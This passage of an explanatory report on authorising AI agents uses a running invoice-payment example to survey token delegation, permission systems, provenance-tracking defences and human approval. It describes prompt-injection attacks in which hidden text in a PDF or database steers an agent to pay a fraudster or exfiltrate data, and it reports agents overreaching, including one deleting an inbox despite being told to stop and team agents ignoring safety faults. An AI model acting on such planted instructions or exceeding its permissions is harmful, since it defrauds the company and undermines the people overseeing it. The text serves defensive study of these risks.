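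Another draft submitted to the IETF would adapt transaction tokens to agents. Each time one agent hands over to another, a central service replaces the token and updates a field that describes the chain of agents. The "sub" and "act" fields stay as they were when the transaction started.

The standard by Jones and colleagues records a chain differently. It puts the current actor in the outer "act" field and nests earlier actors inside it. When the PDF subagent asks for a file, its outer "act" field would identify the subagent under the standard but the invoice agent under the draft. A document store built for one convention would apply the wrong agent's limits if it received the other.

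McGuinness (2026) points out in an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, that existing specifications do not represent delegated actors consistently across different kinds of token. Until the IETF settles this, a company that connects products from several vendors should test what each one writes in the "act" field.

### When the employer's login system decides

In the MCP procedure above, the manager approves the connection in a browser. If 300 employees each connected an assistant to ten services, they would see 3,000 approval screens in total, and the security team would not control any of those decisions.

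The Identity Assertion grant moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees already use to log in. The OAuth working group has adopted the draft that describes it, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026). An employee logs in to an application through the identity provider. When the application needs to use another service, it requests a signed statement that identifies the employee, the application and the service. The provider checks the company's policy before signing. The application then gives the statement to the service's authorization server, which applies its own policy and issues its own access token.

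The Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* lets administrators keep a list of approved MCP servers that employees can use without approving each one themselves. When an employee leaves, the company can end their access in one place, although a service may still accept an access token it has already issued. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, has added support in a private beta. Its server still creates its own limited tokens after checking the company's statement.

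In terms of the intersection rule, the company now decides G as well as O. This is reasonable for company documents, since the employer already decides who may read them. It is less reasonable for an employee's mailbox, because an assistant could gain access without the employee's agreement. The required fields identify the user and the application but not the particular agent, so two agents inside the same application could look alike. The grant also starts from a user's login, so it suits an employee's assistant better than an invoice agent that works under the company's own authority.

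### What goes wrong after several handovers

Instructions can be lost as a task passes from agent to agent, even when every party in the chain is identified. Suppose the manager tells the invoice agent to pay everything under €2,000 except invoices from a supplier the company is in dispute with. The invoice agent gives a list of approved invoices to a scheduling agent without mentioning the dispute. The scheduling agent has a valid token and a clear task, so it pays the supplier. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in a long chain may act as an "unthinking router", carrying out any request that does not break an obvious rule. They want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it.

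Authority can also widen as it is delegated, even though it should shrink. Jones and colleagues point out that a token covers every combination of the scopes and services in the request. Suppose the invoice agent needs to read supplier records and write payments. If it requests "read" and "write" for both services in a single token, it also gets the right to change supplier records, which a fraudster would need to make the company pay a new bank account. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids the problem.

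Under the token exchange standard, a token's record of earlier actors is for information only. A service must base its decision on the subject, the current actor and the token's other top-level fields. If a company distrusts a certain agent, the payment system therefore cannot refuse a request because that agent appears earlier in the chain. The authorization server has to refuse the exchange instead. A new token is also largely independent of the one the agent exchanged for it, so cancelling the old token does not automatically cancel the new one.

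The confused deputy is the hardest of these problems to prevent, because attenuation controls only what a parent passes down, not the results a subagent sends back. The fraudster's notice about a new bank account reaches the invoice agent in this way. The PDF subagent has no right to pay anyone, but the invoice agent may act on its report. Every token in this chain is correctly narrowed, so preventing the fraud depends on treating the report as untrusted, like the PDF itself.

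Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak" for long delegation chains. At certain points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the start for new authority. Only the second option helps the company with the invoice agent, since software cannot pay damages. Their paper is mainly a set of design proposals, with example messages that developers could add to existing protocols.

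### Agents that check less in a team

Delegation also changes how carefully agents work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The instructions included a warning that a missed case would be fatal.

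The agents had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The researchers deliberately made these goals incompatible to measure which one the agents would sacrifice. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of $1,445. An average of $1,000 allows treatment for only 14 patients, so the program could catch at most half the cases.

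Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not message one another. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs caught about 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than a single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

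The ranking was different on a second task, involving a program that recommends news articles. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

To find the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and check whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. The agents mostly kept to their assigned parts, and some that noticed a problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of human bystanders.

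They then tried different ways of organising the team. Across the five models, the average effects on the sepsis task were as follows:

| Change from the basic team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| A written safety specification from the project manager | 15.2 | 6% |
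| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Both a specification and a safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the whole system did not reliably work either. Naming one programmer as safety lead worked much better, and combining a safety lead with a specification was the most reliable arrangement on both programming tasks. In further tests, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with Opus 4.1.

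The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so there is good evidence that working in a team caused the drop in safety on these tasks. They did not randomly assign which agents would run a test, so it is less certain that differences in testing, noticing problems and fixing them explain the drop. The evidence for that explanation was also weaker for the news program, where those steps consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. All the models came from one company, and both programming tasks forced a choice between safety and cost that handling an ordinary invoice does not.

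The safety lead had the power to change any file in the project, including other programmers' work. This is hard to reconcile with attenuation, which gives each agent only the access its own part of the task requires. For example, an agent that can read only one PDF cannot notice that the payment as a whole makes no sense.

The company with the invoice agent can reconcile the two by giving one agent wide read access but little power to act. This checking agent could read the invoice, the purchase order, the supplier record and the proposed payment. It could hold a payment for a clerk to examine, but it could not make or change one. If a malicious PDF misled the checking agent too, its own rights would let it do no more than delay a legitimate payment or fail to stop a bad one, which would still be subject to the payment system's own limits.

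## Limiting what an agent may do during a task

The finance manager tells the invoice agent to pay every invoice that matches its purchase order, but doesn't say how to check for a match. For invoice 1017, the agent could open the one order the invoice refers to, or it could export all the company's purchase orders and search them. Both methods find the order, but exporting requires permission to read every order.

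Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should begin when the agent picks a plan. They write G for the permissions the agent already has and A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one that satisfies

A(π) ⊆ G

and should ask for more only if it finds none. Agents often choose worse than this. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30% of the time.

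Zhou and Zhang survey three main ways to enforce limits while an agent works. A company can check each tool call against rules, derive permissions from the task or the agent's plan, or track where data came from and restrict where it may go.

### Rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It compares every call with a list of rules about the tool's name and inputs. For invoice 1017, the rules might look like this, in a simplified form of Progent's notation:

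```
forbid make_payment when { not (account in approved_accounts) }
allow  make_payment when { invoice == 1017 and amount <= 2000 }
allow  find_order   when { invoice == 1017 }
```

Suppose the agent tries to pay €1,900 to the fraudster's account because of the white text in the PDF. Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules, and the account is not on the approved list, so it blocks the payment. It then returns an error message with an instruction to finish the task another way. If the agent tries to open the payroll instead, Progent blocks the call by default because no rule mentions that tool. The check does not use a language model, so nothing in the PDF can change the result.

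Writing such rules by hand for every task would be a lot of work. Progent can have a language model write the first set from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, then compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow only calls that the old rules also allowed, the change is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

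This comparison can let a harmful rule through without approval. Suppose the company had left out the "forbid" rule, so that the invoice agent could pay any account. The hidden notice might then lead the model to propose a rule that allows payments only to the fraudster's account. Because that rule permits fewer payments than before, it counts as a narrowing and needs no approval. The company should write the rule about accounts itself, as one of Progent's permanent rules, which generated rules cannot override.

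Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. In the 2026 revision of their paper, an agent running on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without. On a second test suite, Agent Security Bench, the rate of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, the researchers accepted every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

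Some models newer than GPT-4o resist these attacks better even without a defence. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. In a more recent test, reported in *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) ran an earlier release of Progent with hand-written rules and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no attack succeeded. The agent completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks, compared with 68.8% and 96.2% without a defence, a drop of about eight or nine percentage points.

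Progent does not stop an attack that needs only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into favouring the seller's product among several valid ones. Progent also does not restrict the text the agent writes, so a malicious PDF could make the invoice agent tell the manager that a supplier has been paid when it has not. Zhou and Zhang add that a tool can change while keeping the same name. If the maker of the PDF reader changes it to send each file to an outside service, the old rule still allows the call, and the company unknowingly discloses its invoices.

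Many companies lack even this much protection. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but do not authorise each call by default.

### Permissions derived from the task

A fixed rule may suit one task and not another. For example, an agent should forward an email when the user has asked it to, but not when the user only wanted a summary. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each request.

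A separate language model writes the policy from the request and context that the developer has chosen to trust. For the invoice agent, this could include the supplier record and the purchase orders but not the mailbox or the PDFs. The model might produce a rule that allows a payment for invoice 1017 only if it is for €1,240, the amount on the order, and goes to the account on record. The model also gives a reason in plain English, which the finance manager can read before the agent starts. Ordinary code then enforces the rule. The fraudster's notice cannot influence the policy because the model that writes the policy never receives the PDF.

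The same separation makes some tasks impossible to plan for. If the manager writes "do what the supplier asks in the attached letter", the model has to write the rules without knowing what the letter asks. The rules can also be clumsy. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, the rule allows an agent to reply to urgent work emails only if the subject contains "urgent". This would block a reply to an urgent email with the subject "Server down".

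In a test of 20 file and email tasks, an agent using Gemini 1.5 Pro completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a policy that banned all changes. In another test, a planted email asked the agent to forward security reports to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. These tests were small and used a model that is now very old and only one planted request, so they show that the idea can work but not how often it fails.

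Newer work reports much better scores. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, which grants permission for the specific operations a task implies, such as one payment to one supplier, rather than for a kind of operation. In tests on AgentDojo, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani et al., 2026) cautions that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may lead to broader permission than the user intended.

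### Permissions derived from the plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases an agent's permissions on the steps the agent proposes instead of the user's words. Online services already define scopes for OAuth, and the system looks for the smallest set of these that covers the plan.

Suppose the invoice agent plans to read an email and make a payment. The mail service has a "mail.read" scope that covers three tools and a "mail.full" scope that covers twelve, including deletion. The payment service has "payments.create", which covers one tool, and "payments.manage", which covers five. MiniScope treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. If each scope's score is the number of tools it covers, the lowest-scoring combination that covers both steps is "mail.read" and "payments.create", at 3 + 1 = 4. The broadest would score 12 + 5 = 17. MiniScope asks the user to confirm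 any scope the user has not yet granted, and blocks calls outside the granted scopes.

Finding the smallest set of permissions is an optimisation problem that ordinary software solves exactly. When Zhu and colleagues gave the job to language models, commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time and open models 20% to 34%. The tests used made-up requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. MiniScope added no more than 7% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted the user for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of user.

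Those tests measured permissions, delay and user effort, but not blocked attacks. MiniScope would allow the €1,900 payment because "payments.create" covers a payment to anyone. Zhu and colleagues accept this so that the user is asked fewer questions.

The smallest set of permissions for a plan may also be more than the task needs. If the agent plans to export the order book when the task doesn't require it, MiniScope will still correctly find that the plan needs access to the order book. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best answer is unique. One set of permissions might expose the mailbox and another the shared drive, yet the two could rank equally. The company may care a lot which one it gets, so somebody should decide before the software picks one.

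### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the agent itself works. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it divides the job between two language models. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. For invoice 1017, the planning model might write:

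```
text    = read_pdf("1017.pdf")
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the order number and amount", text)
order   = find_order(invoice.order_number)
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    make_payment(order.supplier_account, order.amount)
```

The planning model finishes this program before anyone opens the PDF. The quarantined model then reads the fraudster's white text and may be misled by it, but it can only fill in an order number and an amount. A wrong number might make the company pay a genuine supplier too early. The quarantined model cannot add a step to the program, and the program takes the supplier's account details from the order. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

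The planning model could have written a worse program that takes the account number from the PDF. The hidden text would then determine where the money goes without adding a step. CaMeL guards against this by labelling each value with its source. Before a tool runs, CaMeL checks the labels against a policy, such as "the account in a payment must come from the supplier record". Without such a policy, a CaMeL agent running that program would pay the fraudster.

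Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a security gap in how agents pass messages to each other. They built a team of three CaMeL agents on GPT-5.2 and told it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both followed their programs. But the agent in charge put the summary into its message to the third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, wrote a program that included the extra email, and sent the data out.

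The invoice agent could make the same mistake if it copied text from a PDF into its instructions to another agent. Multi-CaMeL fixes this by sending instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL by itself, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Attacks in the test suite therefore rarely exploited this flaw, but an attacker who knows about it can target it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

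According to Zhou and Zhang, Fides tracks the secrecy and trustworthiness of data throughout an agent's work, and GAAP records what an agent has disclosed in earlier tasks.

### How the defences compare

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tracks where data comes from without asking the agent to write a program. Before work starts, a language model receives only the user's request and a list of reviewed tools, and writes a permit for each expected action. The permit for invoice 1017 could require the account to come from the supplier record and the amount to come from the purchase order, and allow only one use. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the permits. If the agent needs a step that the permits do not cover, a separate model decides whether to add one.

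Li and colleagues compared their system with 11 others on four test suites. AgentDojo and ASB are the suites that Shi and colleagues used, AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps, and MCPTox hides it in the descriptions of tools. These are some of their results for agents running on the model Qwen3-max:

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeed: AgentDojo | ASB | AgentLAB | MCPTox |
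|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 40.2% | 76.3% | 38.1% |
| Spotlighting (marking untrusted text) | 70.1% | 11.2% | 38.1% | 74.4% | 36.2% |
| PromptArmor (removing suspicious text) | 63.2% | 0.8% | 24.2% | 60.3% | 22.4% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 35.2% | 12.3% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 29.4% | 6.1% |

A perfect score on AgentDojo does not prove that a system is safe. CaMeL and ToolFence both stopped every attack there, yet about a third of the AgentLAB attacks succeeded against each. AgentLAB's attackers plant several false records that each look like a normal part of the job, until the harmful step seems necessary. A patient fraudster would target an invoice agent in the same way.

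The comparison probably makes ToolFence look better than it is. Its developers ran the tests, and the attack texts were fixed in advance, so none of them targeted ToolFence specifically. CaMeL depends on its model writing good programs, so it might fail fewer tasks with a stronger model. CaMeL also took 81.7 seconds per task, compared with 10.3 for ToolFence and 6.3 for an undefended agent. For 40 invoices a day, CaMeL would add about 50 minutes of computing, which is tolerable for a company that pays its suppliers overnight.

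ToolFence seems to work because it checks sources. When Li and colleagues removed those checks in a test with the model Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

In a further experiment, ToolFence allowed 5 of 285 unauthorised actions. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's bank account as that of a "new landlord". The check passed because the account came from the right source. A company has the same weakness if a fraudster posing as a supplier phones a clerk and gets a new account added to the supplier record. Every rule that relies on the record will then approve payments to the fraudster.

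### Ten payments to one new account

Suppose that call succeeds, and the supplier has ten open orders for €1,900 each. The supplier sends ten genuine invoices, and the agent pays all of them in one day to the fraudster's account. The company loses €19,000, even though each payment is under the €2,000 limit and the total is under the daily limit of €20,000.

The company needs a rule about new accounts. For a proposed payment of amount *a*, the payment system could require all of the following:

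- *a* ≤ €2,000
- *a* + everything paid today ≤ €20,000
- if the account is less than 30 days old in the supplier record, *a* + everything already paid to accounts less than 30 days old ≤ €2,000

The first payment to the fraudster passes, because €1,900 is below €2,000. The second would bring the total for new accounts to €3,800, so the system blocks it and the remaining eight. The loss falls from €19,000 to €1,900. The rule has to count all new accounts together, or a fraudster with ten new accounts could still collect €1,900 through each. A genuine new supplier's second invoice may also have to go to a clerk. A fraudster who waits 30 days before the first payment will get past the rule, unless the supplier notices the missing money first.

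To enforce this rule, the payment system must remember earlier requests. The ten requests have the same amount and the same account, so a check that considers each one by itself must approve all ten or refuse all ten. The system already keeps one running total for the daily limit, and it must now also record when each account was added and what that account has received since. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) uses the term "session-level action risks" for actions that seem reasonable alone but not in light of what came before.

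Muruaga's system records an agent's actions during a session and checks each new action against that history. An administrator lists actions that may not be combined. For example, an agent that has changed a supplier's bank details could be barred from making a payment in the same session. The administrator can also set a budget. In one of Muruaga's tests, the budget was two transfers and the system refused a third. A subagent starts from its parent's count, so delegating work does not reset it.

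Muruaga tested the rules on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, so the results did not depend on whether the model resisted the attack. The rules reduced the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the task and channel, to zero. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. The agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks under the strictest settings, or 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person could approve important actions.

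The protection depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On InjecAgent, another test suite, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when one combination was missing, 39.9% of them succeeded. Muruaga alone designed the system, the lists and the most elaborate attacks, so an outside attacker might well find combinations not on the list.

ToolFence also tracks the use of each permit. It reserves one use before a payment goes out, counts the use when the payment is confirmed, and returns it only if it can verify that no payment took place. If the connection fails and the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved, so an agent that tries again after a timeout cannot pay invoice 1017 twice.

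Neither system would stop the ten payments if the company handled each invoice as a separate task. ToolFence would issue ten permits, each for one payment, and Muruaga's history would restart with each invoice. In Muruaga's tests, an attacker who read data in one session and sent it in the next succeeded. The company should therefore keep the totals for new accounts in the payment system, which receives payments from every session.

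Two copies of the agent can still exceed a limit on total payments if both check it at the same moment. Each finds that the company has paid nothing to new accounts, and each sends €1,900. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the system to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. Another method is to divide the allowance in advance. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that takes a subagent's budget out of its parent's, so that the two cannot spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with €20,000 could have given a subagent minus €5,000 and ended up with €25,000. The developers fixed this in the next version, but the error shows that code that enforces limits also needs testing.

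### Misuse within the limits

Some researchers object that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) concede that their own system cannot ensure "that the *correct* action is performed".

AC4A gives an agent permission for an action on a particular part of an application, such as reading the calendar for 15 October 2026. When the agent makes a request, AC4A works out which permissions the request needs and allows it only if the agent has all of them. The same method works for agents that use web pages. If an agent asked to find room for a meeting tries to delete another appointment, AC4A stops it unless it has permission to change that day's calendar. But a user who wants a meeting moved has to grant that permission, which would also let the agent delete the day's other appointments.

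Muruaga's results suggest how large this gap can be. InjecAgent includes 510 attacks that do direct harm, many with a single action. The full list of forbidden combinations did not block 60.4% of the 510 attacks, because the harmful action was one the agent was allowed to take.

The objection is right, but it matters less when permissions are more detailed. An agent with permission to "make payments" can do a great deal of harm. If it may only pay €1,240 once, for invoice 1017, to an account the supplier has used for years, it can do very little. But each added detail can also block honest work. Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate these systems, and want tests to count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

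Even detailed rules cover only facts that a computer can look up. Suppose the goods for invoice 1017 arrive broken, and a warehouse worker mentions this in an email. The order matches, the amount is €1,240 and the account is correct, so all the mechanisms described here would allow the payment. A clerk who had read the email would withhold it. The invoice agent might do so too, but permissions cannot ensure that it does.

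## Deciding which actions a person must approve

A clerk may know something that no permission check covers, such as that the goods for invoice 1017 arrived broken. The company can use such knowledge by having software block certain agent actions until a person approves them.

Approval should give a person the chance to stop a harmful action before it happens, and give the company evidence that somebody consented to it. It does little for either purpose if the person clicks "allow" without reading. Who then carries the legal blame is a separate question.

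Approval works only if requests are rare enough for someone to read each one. Each request must also contain enough information to judge it, such as whether a payment is going to a new bank account. The person needs time to refuse, and the system must carry out only the action it displayed. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched an agent depended on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, and how much time and energy they had.

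Software outside the model has to enforce the pause for approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop. The company's payment system should therefore hold the money until a person approves the payment, whatever the agent does.

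### Two hundred requests or four

Suppose the invoice agent makes five tool calls for each invoice. It opens the email, gets the text of the PDF, finds the purchase order, looks up the supplier and makes the payment. If the finance manager has to approve every call, 40 invoices a day produce 200 requests. At 15 seconds each, approving them takes 50 minutes.

Only one call in five moves money, so requiring approval only for payments would cut the number of requests to 40 a day. Requiring it only for new payees and payments above €1,000 might cut that to four. The manager could then spend five minutes on each request, long enough to phone a supplier, and finish in 20 minutes.

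The drawback is that nobody checks the other payments. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 bad payments are small ones to existing payees, such as a second payment of a €600 invoice. Suppose also that the manager stops every bad payment when they read the request, but none when they click "approve" without reading it. All these rates, including those in the table, are assumptions.

| Requests the manager approves without reading | Bad payments out of 100 that go through if the manager must approve everything | Bad payments out of 100 that go through if the manager approves only new payees and payments above €1,000 |
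|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 90% | 90 | 92 |

If the manager is equally inattentive in both cases, asking less often lets more bad payments through. Doing so helps only if the manager reads each request more carefully when there are four a day instead of 200. If the share of unread requests fell from 90% to 10%, the number of bad payments that get through would fall from 90 to 28.

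### How people respond to requests

NIST warned about consent fatigue in August 2026, comparing it to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends someone repeated login requests until they approve one. An agent that asks for approval too often can also teach its user to approve requests out of habit. Those approvals don't provide accountability, because they don't show that anyone considered the action.

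NIST gave no figures, but developers of coding agents have published some. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before changing files or running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Neither post gives the number of requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, as Anthropic points out, so a careful user would also have approved nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that they give plans more thought.

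An experiment provides better evidence that people approve requests carelessly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

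The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a finance manager handling real money. But even a manager five times as careful would approve about a third of the dangerous requests. Anthropic also has a product that replaces these requests, which may give it an interest in the result.

Many users avoid approval requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had turned permission checks off at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Some of these users may have had good reason to trust the agent more.

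A sandbox can reduce approval requests without requiring more trust in the agent. Claude Code can run commands inside one without approval, as long as it stays within certain folders and network addresses. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported 84% fewer requests in internal use, again without giving a sample size. The same reduction would leave the invoice agent with 32 requests a day instead of 200.

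*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), by Alexandra Michael and Franziska Roesner, surveys 21 proposals and five commercial agents. According to Yan, it finds that current systems often make users choose between constant requests for approval and automated review that is hard to understand.

### Approving a plan in advance

The manager could approve one plan each morning instead of many separate actions. NIST mentions that AI developers are working on "flight plans", which would let a person approve an agent's actions in advance. The invoice agent's plan might list the day's 40 payments with their amounts and accounts.

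This method assumes that the agent can plan its actions in advance and that separate software enforces the plan. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may need to look at some data before it can plan. They suggest allowing limited exploration first and asking for approval of anything further. The invoice agent could read the mail and purchase orders overnight, then present its list in the morning.

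An approved plan can go out of date. If the manager approves the list at 9:00 and a supplier's bank details change at 11:00, the payment to that supplier should need a new approval. Retries cause a similar problem. When a €1,240 payment times out, a conventional program sends the same request again, and the payment system can recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may instead rethink the task and split the request. Two payments of €620 would not look like a repeat of the first attempt, so the company could pay the invoice twice.

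People also tend to skim long lists. A reviewer may give a bad payment on line 31 no more attention than if it had been the 31st separate request, so the list should start with payments that involve new accounts or large amounts.

### Rules about consequences

People who do not program may find it hard to write rules about individual tools. Yan tested rules about consequences instead. Before the agent started, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

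The study had 113 participants without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, another decided only on those a model passed to them, and a third set rules.

| Method | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked |
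|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| Review by a model first | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Rules about consequences | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules did worst, mainly because people used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. None of the actions that read private information was necessary, so people could have chosen "never" without hindering the task, but only 10 of 35 did. People also approved 24 of the 56 actions that they had earlier said an agent should never take. They felt equally in control with all three methods.

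This result weakens the case for asking less often. The group with rules got about 40% fewer requests than the group asked to approve every action, yet approved a larger share of the actions they had not asked for. The comparison isn't conclusive, because participants' own rules determined which requests they saw, and nobody could lose real money. But a company should not assume that the manager will read requests carefully just because there are only four a day.

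Software also has to match each tool with its consequences. Yan built a classifier that does this using the tool's name, description and input format. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. It might miss tools with misleading descriptions more often.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs for involving users, in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. It found that user input could make agents much safer and that help from a model could reduce the user's effort, but no design was best in every situation. In one example, someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. The agent may be unable to tell whether the sender is a relative, but the user would know.

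One of the Janus designs turns a single decision into a broader rule, which may not suit the next case. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a more cautious system, in which "Always Allow" applies only within set limits. This seems wise, since 13 of the 16 people in its user study said they clicked "Always Allow" simply to dismiss requests. If the finance manager clicked it for the same reason, the approval might cover only future payments to one supplier, up to €1,240.

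### A second model as reviewer

A company can also have a second model review the agent's actions. Anthropic introduced such a system, auto mode, in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August. According to Anthropic, the reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the review, and a malicious instruction in a file does not reach the reviewing model directly.

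A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. At those rates, the invoice agent's 200 daily calls would produce about one false alarm a day instead of 17.

The two checks together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

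In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but missed 116. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the modes were not randomly assigned and the tasks may have differed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

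OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar option for its coding agent, Codex, in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox. In a sample of internal use from March 2026, OpenAI found that this reviewer approved 99.1% of requests. Like the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users, this figure doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful, because most of the requests may have been safe.

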